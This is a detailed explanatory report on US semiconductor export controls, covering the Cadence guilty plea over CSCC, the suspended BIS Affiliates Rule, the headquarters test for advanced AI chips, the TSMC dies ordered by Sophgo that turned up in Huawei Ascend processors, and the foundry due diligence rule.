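Some Cadence employees concealed CSCC's connection to the university. According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff on the day the university was listed to say that sales to it would need licences. About three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. In October 2019, another employee had a colleague recall a weekly email and send a new version that did not link CSCC to the Chinese military.

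Senior staff outside China also had reason to question the sales to CSCC. In 2016, a vice president responsible for the Asia-Pacific region told a colleague that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, the project that had put the university on the list. In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that the deals involved no prohibited user or use, but the sales continued. Cadence's US lawyers found CSCC's connection to the university in September 2020, after a change in the rules on military users led them to examine customers more closely.

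In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to violate export controls, subject to a judge's approval. It admitted that it and its subsidiary, through their employees, knew that CSCC was the university, which is a stronger finding than the "reason to know" in the civil case. The Justice Department counted at least 59 exports, compared with BIS's 56. The difference may be because the department dated the conspiracy from February 2015, while the earliest export in BIS's charges was in September 2015. Cadence agreed to criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and a civil penalty of $95.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, leaving a total of more than $140 million.

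Cadence also broke the rules by dealing with a company that was not on the list at the time. After cutting off CSCC, it agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer with some of the same staff. A Cadence manager wrote that the two were "the same customer". Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred to Phytium software and design technology that it had exported to CSCC.

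BIS relied on General Prohibition Ten, which forbids a company to sell, move, service or otherwise deal with an item when it knows that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS therefore did not need to show that Phytium was a restricted party. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March 2021, before any hardware had moved. BIS put Phytium on the Entity List about a week later.

### The gap for unlisted affiliates

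Under the older standard, a listed company's subsidiary can lawfully buy goods that its parent cannot. Suppose a listed Chinese manufacturer wholly owns a separate trading company in Singapore that is not itself listed. The trading company can buy an item from a US supplier for its own use if the item needs no licence for Singapore. The sale is unlawful, however, if the supplier knows that the trading company will pass the item to its parent.

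Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and corporate ownership, quotes BIS guidance that a sale to an affiliate would probably be a violation if the affiliate acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for the listed party. BIS also encourages sellers who know they are dealing with an affiliate to take extra steps to ensure that the goods do not end up with the listed party. But the seller often cannot see what happens after delivery, and the subsidiary and its parent may share warehouses, staff or computer systems.

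BIS can restrict an unlisted affiliate by adding it to the list, as it did with SJ Semiconductor and with dozens of Huawei companies in 2019. BIS must first identify the company, collect specific evidence about it, win a majority vote in the committee that manages the list, and publish a notice. Meanwhile, the listed group can register another company. BIS argued that this cycle used up its resources and still left a risk that new companies would obtain goods for their listed owners.

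### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

The Affiliates Rule replaces this search for individual subsidiaries with an ownership threshold. It restricts any foreign company if one or more listed parties own at least 50% of it, directly or through other companies. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long applied a similar rule to companies owned by people and firms under US financial sanctions. The Affiliates Rule covers subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, and subsidiaries of certain parties under Treasury sanctions.

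Shares held by different listed owners count together, even if the owners have no connection with each other. In BIS's own example, listed Company A owns 35% of Company C and listed Company B owns 15%. The total is 50%, so C is restricted. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too. A small change in A's stake produces a different result:

| Ownership | Share that counts | Does the rule restrict the company? |
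|---|---|---|
| A owns 35% of C, and B owns 15% | 50% | Yes |
| That C owns 50% of D | 50% | Yes |
| A owns 34% of C, and B owns 15% | 49% | No |
| That C owns 100% of D | 0% | No, unless D has other restricted owners |

The calculation starts again at each level. Once C crosses the threshold, the rule treats it like a listed company and counts all of its stake in D. In the first two rows, A and B together have a 25% economic interest in D, because they own half of C and C owns half of D. In the last two rows, they have a 49% interest in D, but the rule does not restrict D. The rule can therefore reach companies at the end of a long chain of 50% stakes, even if the listed owners have a very small interest in them, but a single 49% holding can keep a whole group outside it.

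If a company's owners are under different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company. In the example, sellers need a licence to send A any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For B, they need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides applications case by case. C is subject to A's restrictions, and would be even if A held 15% and B held 35%.

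The foreign direct product rule works the same way. If listed companies together own 50% of a business, the Huawei version of the rule applies to that business when any one of those owners is a "footnote 1" company, even one with only a 15% stake. A non-US sensor maker would then have to examine its factory equipment before selling to the business, even though Huawei does not control it.

A company that is 49% owned by listed parties is not automatically restricted, but BIS regards a significant minority stake held by a listed party, or shared board members, as a red flag that calls for more checks by the seller. BIS can also list such a company by name if it has specific evidence against it. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a buyer but not how much, it must determine the percentage, obtain a licence or identify an applicable licence exception before shipping.

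The calculation leaves out other relationships. As Kharon explains, a listed party may control a company, for example through its board, without owning half of it. The restriction passes to a listed company's subsidiaries but not to its parent, so an unlisted parent can still buy. A sister company under the same parent can too, if no listed party has a large enough stake in it. A front company may have no shareholding link to the company it serves. An ownership calculation might therefore miss a possible front such as Sophgo, the Chinese designer that ordered TSMC dies later found in Huawei processors.

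### From the trade deal to January 2027

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks. During that time, a temporary licence allowed some sales that the rule would otherwise have blocked. The licence covered sales to certain allied countries and, in countries without an embargo, to some joint ventures involving US or allied companies, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note by Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden.

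On 30 October, after trade negotiations with China, the US government announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. In return, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic products need, for the same period. The formal dates of the US suspension are 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Because the suspension covered the whole rule, it also exempted the affiliates of listed non-Chinese companies.

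The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. In September, according to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signalled an extension, citing efforts to reach a wider agreement with China. On 5 November, BIS filed an extension that postponed the rule until 10 January 2027. As of early December, the rule was still due to return on that date unless BIS acted again.

### Arguments for and against the rule

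BIS's main argument is that restricting only listed names encourages evasion, because a restricted company can regain access to American goods by registering a new company much more easily than BIS can investigate and list it. The Affiliates Rule removes that advantage for any company that the listed party openly owns. It also shifts more of the work to sellers, who can ask a customer about its ownership before agreeing to supply it. Egan and colleagues report that the rule has broad bipartisan support.

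The most common practical objection is the burden on sellers, and BIS accepted part of it. Checking ownership takes longer than checking names, particularly when the owner is a private company that publishes little. The Consolidated Screening List would also no longer include every company that the Entity List restrictions cover. BIS answered that exporters should already be checking ownership under the Treasury rule and that commercial services can help.

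This answer works better for American exporters than for foreign ones. Treasury's sanctions apply mainly to Americans and to business that passes through the United States, whereas the EAR still apply to goods after they leave the country. A distributor in Malaysia reselling American chips to a local factory may never have had to calculate anyone's ownership under Treasury's rule. BIS expected the main Entity List change to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year, but this figure reflects little of the cost of compliance, because companies would also have to check many buyers who turned out to need no licence, and might drop others without applying for one.

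Hidden ownership is a harder problem because BIS can hold sellers liable for unintentional violations. A seller that makes an honest inquiry and calculates a listed party's share as 48% has still committed a violation if the true figure is 52%. An affiliate can ask the government to exclude it from the restriction, and BIS may publish guidance about particular companies, but neither helps a seller that has no reason to suspect the listed owner exists.

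A listed company that owns 60% of a subsidiary could also get under the threshold by selling an 11% stake to a friendly investor, while keeping control through the board. BIS invited comments on whether to set the limit below 50%. A lower limit would cover more of these arrangements but require sellers to investigate smaller shareholdings, including those in companies that a listed investor does not control.

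China's response has been the most effective objection to the Affiliates Rule so far. The 2025 deal shows that China wanted the rule withdrawn and could offer something valuable in exchange, though it does not prove that China introduced its rare-earth controls because of the rule. The deal also weakens the US government's claim that national security requires the rule. When BIS adopted the rule, it said that the older standard did not adequately protect the country, but six weeks later it returned to that standard as part of a trade agreement. Supporters can reply that access to rare earths is also a security interest and that the suspension is temporary.

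BIS has not yet responded to the public comments on the rule. It received them by 29 October 2025, the day before the government announced the suspension. In the notice extending the suspension, BIS said it had not considered them but would do so in later rulemaking.

The GlobalFoundries and Cadence cases are little evidence of how much the rule would achieve. SJ Semiconductor had its own entry, and BIS treated CSCC as the university itself, so the sales to both were already unlawful. Sales to an unlisted subsidiary for its own use are lawful and therefore don't lead to penalties, so it is hard to measure how much trade the gap allows.

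### The headquarters test for advanced AI chips

The United States identifies Chinese-owned buyers of advanced AI chips by where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters, rather than relying on the Entity List. This headquarters-based requirement dates from 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026.

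| | Affiliates Rule | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties | Companies whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| Goods | Whatever the owners' entries cover, often everything subject to the EAR | Advanced AI chips and related computing products |
| Must an owner be on a list? | Yes | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | In force |

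For example, the Affiliates Rule would not restrict the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company that is not on any list, and the subsidiary can buy many ordinary American components without a licence. It does need a licence to buy advanced AI chips, because its parent is in China.

If the Shenzhen parent is on the Entity List, the subsidiary can still buy those ordinary components for its own use during the suspension, but a seller still needs a licence to supply it with advanced AI chips. The headquarters test therefore limits the damage from the suspension for the most sensitive chips, but does little to restrict sales of the older chips, sensors and design tools involved in the GlobalFoundries, Bosch and Cadence cases.

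If it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would also restrict some businesses that the headquarters test does not cover. For example, listed Chinese companies might own half of a Malaysian business whose ultimate parent is a Malaysian group. A seller of AI chips would therefore need to check both a business's shareholders and its ultimate parent.

### The dispute over the May 2026 guidance

BIS issued the guidance because companies had begun to ask whether the headquarters test still applied to the more powerful class of AI chips. The 2023 requirement originally applied to particular buyers. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the more powerful chips into another section, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a seller could conclude that BIS was no longer enforcing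 anything in that provision, including the older test for companies with Chinese parents.

BIS rejected this reading. It said its promise covered only the new requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the headquarters test predated the rule. In BIS's view, the same provision still applied to sales to companies with Chinese parents, even though BIS was not enforcing it against other buyers. BIS also directed readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which suggests it regards some unlicensed sales during the period as possible violations.

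BIS has the better argument on the text. It had not repealed the provision, which still required a licence, and a promise not to enforce new requirements does not naturally cover one from 2023. But BIS took a year to explain which parts of the provision its promise covered, and until then companies had to work it out themselves. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" after May 2025 about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule remained valid. A company that misunderstood which requirements still applied would have a reasonable case for leniency, even if its sales were violations.

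The guidance came out on a Sunday, two days after an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. According to Tech Times, the memo alleged that the administration had in effect removed all restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. Within days, Bloomberg reported a dispute among officials. Tech Times says the gap lasted 18 months, but if it began with the May 2025 announcement, it lasted only about a year before the guidance came out.

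Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports that a single source told the South China Morning Post the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The article describes the purchases as legal, which conflicts with BIS's position.

BIS allows genuine data centre operators that otherwise comply with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips they already have "until further notice". Without this allowance, operators might have broken General Prohibition Ten, the provision BIS used against Cadence, by running chips they knew had been exported unlawfully. The allowance does not protect the companies that sold the chips.

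The November 2026 rule on remote access applied the headquarters test to a data centre's customers as well as its owner. A seller now needs a licence to supply a Malaysian data centre whose parent is American if the seller knows the centre will rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster adds that the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so splitting the rented capacity among them does not avoid it.

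## How TSMC-made chips ended up in Huawei processors

Sophgo, a Chinese company that designs AI chips, was not on any US list when it ordered a die from TSMC, and nobody has publicly shown that Huawei owned shares in it. Dies of the same design later turned up in Huawei's leading AI processor. The discovery led BIS to write new rules for foundries, but more than two years later, BIS has not announced charges against any company involved.

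### From the Huawei ban to the Sophgo orders

TSMC made the main die of Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910. Even the first version of the Huawei rule, from May 2020, required TSMC to get a licence to keep making the die, because the design was Huawei's. TSMC says in its 2022 annual report that it stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September 2020, the day after the deadline for goods already in production. Huawei turned to SMIC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, says that SMIC struggled to get production going and that many of the large dies it made were defective.

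Huawei got some of its TSMC-made chips through Sophgo. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made wafers for Sophgo with its 7-nanometre process, which is advanced enough for powerful AI processors. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the wafers' value at about $500 million. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says in a letter to BIS (2026) that Sophgo ordered the chips as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

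The matter became public in October 2024. On 18 October, TSMC issued a statement after a press report that US officials were looking into its work with Huawei (Fortune, 2024). Four days later, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart at least one Huawei AI accelerator and found an Ascend 910B chip made by TSMC. That month, TSMC also told US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have reached a restricted company or its products.

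According to a Reuters article carried by Claims Journal, TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, and the US government added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. In April 2025, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. The figure was based on a rule that allows fines of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions.

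Sophgo denies any business relationship with Huawei. It said it had given TSMC evidence that it "has nothing to do with the Huawei investigation", according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Huawei denied ever bringing the Ascend 910B to market, although TechInsights had bought a Huawei product that contained one.

US politicians describe Sophgo's role in stronger terms than the public evidence supports. Moolenaar, a Republican, calls it Huawei's "front company". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), calls it "an intermediary shell entity" in her own letter to BIS. A front or shell company exists to act for someone else, but neither letter includes evidence about who owned or directed Sophgo. Moolenaar cites SemiAnalysis, which says only that Huawei bought the wafers through Sophgo,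 and Warren cites press reports. Sophgo might have been a genuine designer that sold to Huawei or to another intermediary.

### How a teardown traces a die

TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for data centre servers, and ground down its processor to expose the silicon, as heise online's *Surprise* describes. Analysts can tell which foundry made a die by looking at it under a microscope, because each foundry's process has a characteristic stack of metal wiring layers, minimum distances between wires, and standard memory cells that designers copy into their circuits. The designer arranges the circuit but has to build it from the foundry's features.

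TechInsights determines features including the process generation, metal stack and memory cells from a die's layout, according to its *Featured Report Analysis*. It used this method to attribute the original Ascend 910 to TSMC's N7+ process. Analysts can measure very fine features, such as the wires in a later Huawei phone chip, which repeat every 32.5 nanometres at the tightest point (James, 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*). They can therefore distinguish a TSMC die from an SMIC die even when they class both processes as "7-nanometre".

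An investigator needs the foundry's records to learn who ordered a die. TSMC prints each product from a layout file supplied by its customer, so it can compare photographs of a die with its stored layouts. A match ties the die to a particular customer's order, because two companies would not independently place billions of transistors in the same positions. Reuters' sources said the die TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend 910B, but they did not say who had made the comparison. Such a match cannot show who carried the dies from Sophgo, or from its assembly contractor, to Huawei.

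Huawei could have saved TSMC dies delivered lawfully before September 2020, so finding one in a Huawei product does not by itself prove a violation. For the Ascend 910B, die size helps rule out this explanation. Tom's Hardware lists its main die at 666 square millimetres, about 46% larger than the original Ascend 910's 456. The two dies are different designs, so old stocks of the 910 die would not explain the one in the 910B.

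In 2025, TechInsights examined several samples of the 910C, the successor to the 910B, and again found TSMC dies, as Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported. TSMC replied that they appeared to be the dies TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. Patel, Nishball and Xie say that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. SMIC also makes dies for these processors, so that finding may reflect which units the investigators managed to buy. This evidence counts against an earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which argues that SMIC makes the dies for both processors and that the deception led TSMC to make more of the original 910 die.

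### How many dies TSMC made

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. The article does not explain how he reached that number. Eight days later, SemiAnalysis published an estimate of 2.9 million without showing its full calculation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, based its estimate on government officials, who said that TSMC had made more than two million dies and that Huawei had all of them.

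The number of finished processors depends on the model, because a 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two. SemiAnalysis assumed that Huawei would make both, with 2.9 million dies going into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. CSIS assumed that all the dies would go into 910Cs, which gives one million processors. Its industry sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, so Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* puts the final number at about 750,000.

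| Estimate | Dies | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Heim, April 2025 | Nearly 3 million | Up to 1.5 million 910Cs, if none fail in packaging |
| SemiAnalysis, April 2025 | 2.9 million | 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs |
| CSIS | More than 2 million | 1 million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses |

The estimates are similar in scale but may not be independent. CSIS's figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with the other two. Moolenaar's letter takes its figure for the wafers' value from SemiAnalysis, so the letter adds no new evidence for that figure. Only TSMC, its customer and the US government have the shipping records that would show the actual number.

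Huawei still had a stock of TSMC dies after supply stopped in October 2024. SemiAnalysis calls this stock a "die bank" and says Huawei relied on it through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC. They expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

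Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas the 910C has two of about 665, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because it now depends much more on SMIC. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, so a foundry with an imperfect process can produce more working ones.

### Where the memory came from

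The 910C samples also contained high-bandwidth memory from two South Korean companies. TechInsights found Samsung memory in one sample and SK Hynix memory in another. Both were HBM2E, a generation that the two companies had introduced years earlier. TechInsights announced in August that it had completed its initial analyses, but that notice gave no findings (TechInsights, 2025).

According to Bloomberg, it is unclear when and how Huawei obtained the memory. SK Hynix said it had stopped all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it complied with US rules and had no business relationship with the companies they cover. Neither statement rules out purchases through other companies, and nor does TSMC's statement about its dies.

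Much of this memory may have reached China legally. BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, seven million of them between those dates. Including other suppliers, they put China's stock at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. They say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Samsung's sales would have broken the Huawei rule only if it knew this would happen.

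Some memory reached China after the controls took effect. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis described a route through CoAsia Electronics, a distributor of Samsung memory, and Faraday, a chip design service company. A contractor packaged the memory beside a cheap logic die, and Faraday shipped the combination to China as a finished chip. BIS restricted memory sold by itself but allowed chips containing it if their computing power was low enough. SemiAnalysis thought the contractor used weak solder so buyers could easily remove the memory. By September it believed the trade had stopped.

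More recent reports describe similar methods. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that smugglers bring in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through Hong Kong and inside decoy processors, and that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM. Huawei also ships memory under its own name without saying who makes it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces HBM in volume. A teardown of the newest processors would help to identify the manufacturer, as it did for the 910C.

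### What "knowledge" means, and when it matters

Whether TSMC broke the law depends partly on what it knew. Under the EAR, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. For example, a sales manager who suspects that an order is for Huawei and tells colleagues not to ask has knowledge under this definition.

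A "red flag" is something abnormal about a transaction that suggests the goods may be going to an improper use, user or destination. Examples in BIS's guidance include a customer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for, and a product that does not fit the buyer's business. A seller who notices a red flag has to look into it, and should hold the sale or apply for a licence if the answers do not remove the concern. If there is no red flag, the seller may generally accept what the customer says, so the guidance protects an exporter whose customer hid the deception well.

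The Export Control Reform Act treats a company's state of mind differently in criminal and civil cases. Violating the rules "willfully" is a crime, with up to 20 years in prison for an individual. The civil provision allows a fine for a violation without mentioning intent. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a US appeals court accepted strict liability under an earlier export law, meaning that an exporter could face civil penalties without proof that it knew of the violation.

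The usual justification is that a mistaken shipment can damage security as much as a deliberate one, and that exporters are best placed to prevent mistakes. Because a conviction can bring prison and a criminal record, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not that the defendant knew which regulation it broke. BIS only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

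Strict liability does not remove a rule's own conditions, and the Huawei rule applies only if the seller knows that Huawei is involved. If Sophgo deceived TSMC completely, TSMC did not violate that rule. GlobalFoundries did not have this defence, because it shipped to a company whose own Entity List entry required a licence.

BIS could also charge TSMC under the controls on advanced AI chips, which depend on how powerful a chip is and whether it is going to China or to a company headquartered there. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. If the die was powerful enough, TSMC needed a licence even if every chip had stayed with Sophgo. A false statement from Sophgo about the die's performance would not change that, though it would be a reason for a smaller fine.

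BIS may find it easier to bring this charge for later shipments. The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. BIS dropped the data-exchange condition in the revision that took effect on 17 November 2023, so a die that was lawful to ship in spring 2023 might have needed a licence in spring 2024.

### What TSMC could have inferred

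Heim argues that TSMC should have refused the order because of the chip's design. The design was for AI applications, and he says TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei. His argument does not require TSMC to have guessed who the real buyer was.

The size of the order was another possible warning. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 80 dies as large as the 910B's. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.9 million dies is right, TSMC must have processed at least 36,000 wafers for a single Sophgo product, and more if some dies were defective. TSMC could have asked who would buy millions of large AI processors from Sophgo. Huawei was an obvious candidate, since it had designed such processors before and lost its manufacturer.

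TSMC had experience with Huawei's designs because it had made the original Ascend 910. An engineer who compared that chip's layout with the newer die's might have recognised similar computing blocks. But the newer die was much larger and arranged differently. Foundries also have little commercial reason to search one customer's design for resemblances to another's, and chip designers expect them to keep layouts confidential. No public evidence shows that anyone at TSMC made the comparison before October 2024.

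TSMC argues in its 2025 annual report that its position in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products, and that it cannot fully ensure that customers or third parties will not divert them. A foundry that ships its wafers to an outside assembly company may never see the finished processor. According to Bloomberg, Sophgo also did not disclose that it would resell the dies to Huawei.

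The annual report adds that foundries may be unable to independently verify the performance features on which export controls depend, which is partly true. A foundry receives a chip's layout as a pattern of shapes, without the full specification, and the chip's speed depends on how the customer packages and runs it. But the foundry can see the die area and transistor count, and it can ask the designer for the rest. Until new US rules took effect in November 2026, TSMC could check the computing power and other characteristics of some Chinese designs to decide whether they fell outside the controls, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

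TSMC has repeatedly said it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Even if this is true of its direct sales, it doesn't settle either legal question. The Huawei rule covers indirect sales if the seller knows about them, and the AI chip controls would apply to Sophgo's order whether or not Huawei was involved.

On the public evidence, the case against TSMC is stronger under the AI chip controls than under the Huawei rule. Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, and BIS can establish the die's performance by technical means. To prove that TSMC knew about Huawei's involvement, BIS would probably need internal evidence like that it published about Seagate, Bosch and Cadence, such as emails in which staff discussed the true customer or dismissed a warning. No such evidence about TSMC has become public. A large order for a Chinese AI chip justified more questions, but it does not prove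 that TSMC was aware of a high probability that the buyer was Huawei.

### Where the investigation stands

By early December 2026 the US government had announced no charge, penalty or settlement against TSMC over the Sophgo dies, though some accounts suggest otherwise. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", but Reuters had reported only a possible penalty. In a letter published in December 2025, Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" (House Select Committee on China, 2025), but in an August 2026 letter he referred to a "potential" $1 billion penalty.

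TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that it is still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information and documents. The only material legal proceeding it lists is a patent dispute, but an inquiry may not count as a legal proceeding until the government brings a case, so its absence from the list does not show that it has ended. BIS also normally sends a company a proposed charging letter before any public announcement.

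The outcome also matters for trade and investment between the United States and Taiwan. When Reuters reported the possible penalty, the United States had just announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese imports, excluding chips, and TSMC had recently promised to invest a further $100 billion in American factories. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called for "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines". Reuters could not determine how the administration would proceed, and there is no public evidence that trade talks have delayed the case.

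Federal law generally gives the government five years from a violation to begin a civil penalty case, and BIS can treat each shipment as a separate violation. If TSMC shipped dies to Sophgo throughout 2023 and 2024, the deadline will be January 2028 for the earliest shipments and October 2029 for those made in October 2024. With each month of delay after January 2028, BIS would lose the ability to penalize the oldest remaining shipments, reducing the value on which it can base a fine. It would have the most time to act on the later shipments, which were subject to stricter AI chip controls.

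A company can agree to extend the deadline, and often does while it negotiates. BIS's 2026 settlements with Applied Materials and Bosch both covered conduct from 2020, which suggests that both companies had agreed to extend it. TSMC has not announced an extension.

Investigators may also have other orders to examine. In his letter, Moolenaar says that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues said they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips from TSMC, and had also obtained data centre processors made on TSMC's more advanced 5-nanometre process. They published no teardown linking those chips to a particular customer's order, whereas the evidence on the 910B linked that chip to Sophgo's.

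## What a foundry must check before it ships

Three months after it became public that TechInsights had found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor, BIS issued what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule, which sets out what foundries must check before they ship advanced chips. It took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. The rule requires a foundry to treat almost any modern logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) as a controlled AI chip unless the foundry has certain evidence that the chip is something else. In November 2026 BIS stopped accepting most of that evidence for Chinese designers' chips, and TSMC and Samsung held back some orders.

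### What a foundry can see

Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its performance, which a foundry often cannot verify. BIS measures this as "total processing performance":

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's performance score is twice its MacTOPS multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and it is doubled because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which puts it under 3A090.a, the code for the more powerful class of AI chips. A chip scoring at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density, the score divided by the die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

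The designer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the layout file, according to BIS's rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). If another company packages the die, it may combine several dies into a much more powerful product.

In October 2023, BIS had tried a simpler test, telling foundries to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a red flag, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire an outside packaging company to build it into a larger product. The memory condition was little help to a foundry that shipped bare wafers, because HBM is added during packaging.

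The 2025 rule relies on facts that are harder for a customer to misrepresent. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the die.

### The presumption

The rule covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, and any logic chip whose transistors are not flat. A foundry or OSAT exporting such a chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centres. 3A090.a normally excludes chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres, so without the second presumption a foundry could clear many chips by repeating a customer's statement that they were for phones.

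If the foundry cannot overcome the presumption, it needs a licence wherever an AI chip of that class would need one. The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so a distributor of finished phones can ignore it. A foundry can overcome it with any one of these:

| Evidence | Who provides it | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Performance datasheet | An approved or authorised designer | The chip is below the performance limits for 3A090.a |
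| Foundry's transistor count | The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | The finished package is below the transistor limit |
| Packager's transistor count | An approved OSAT that packages the chip | The finished package is below the transistor limit |

A genuine AI chip, such as one of Nvidia's, will fail all these tests. A licence exception still lets a foundry send the dies to private companies for further manufacturing if their designer is approved or authorised. The recipient cannot be located or headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have its ultimate parent there. BIS kept this exception in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

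### Approved and authorised designers

BIS's original list of 33 approved designers includes Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, as well as companies better known for other products, such as Boeing and Tesla. Officials from several departments assess each applicant's export record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country cannot apply, so no Chinese designer can be approved.

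BIS created the authorised category for designers it has not vetted individually. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly US allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information for a quarterly report to BIS.

For each authorised designer, the foundry completes a form with 21 questions. Some concern the designer's legitimacy, such as whether it lacks a website or shares an address with a military site. Others cover whether the order is too large for a company of its size, whether it is overpaying, and whether any company in its corporate group is headquartered in China. The foundry must treat any "yes" it cannot explain as a red flag.

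BIS intended this category to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to stay authorised, and its status would have lasted only 180 days after it applied. BIS (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 in a rule of 7 April.

### Counting transistors

The foundry or OSAT adds up the transistors on every die in the package made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. The limit depends on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM:

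| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
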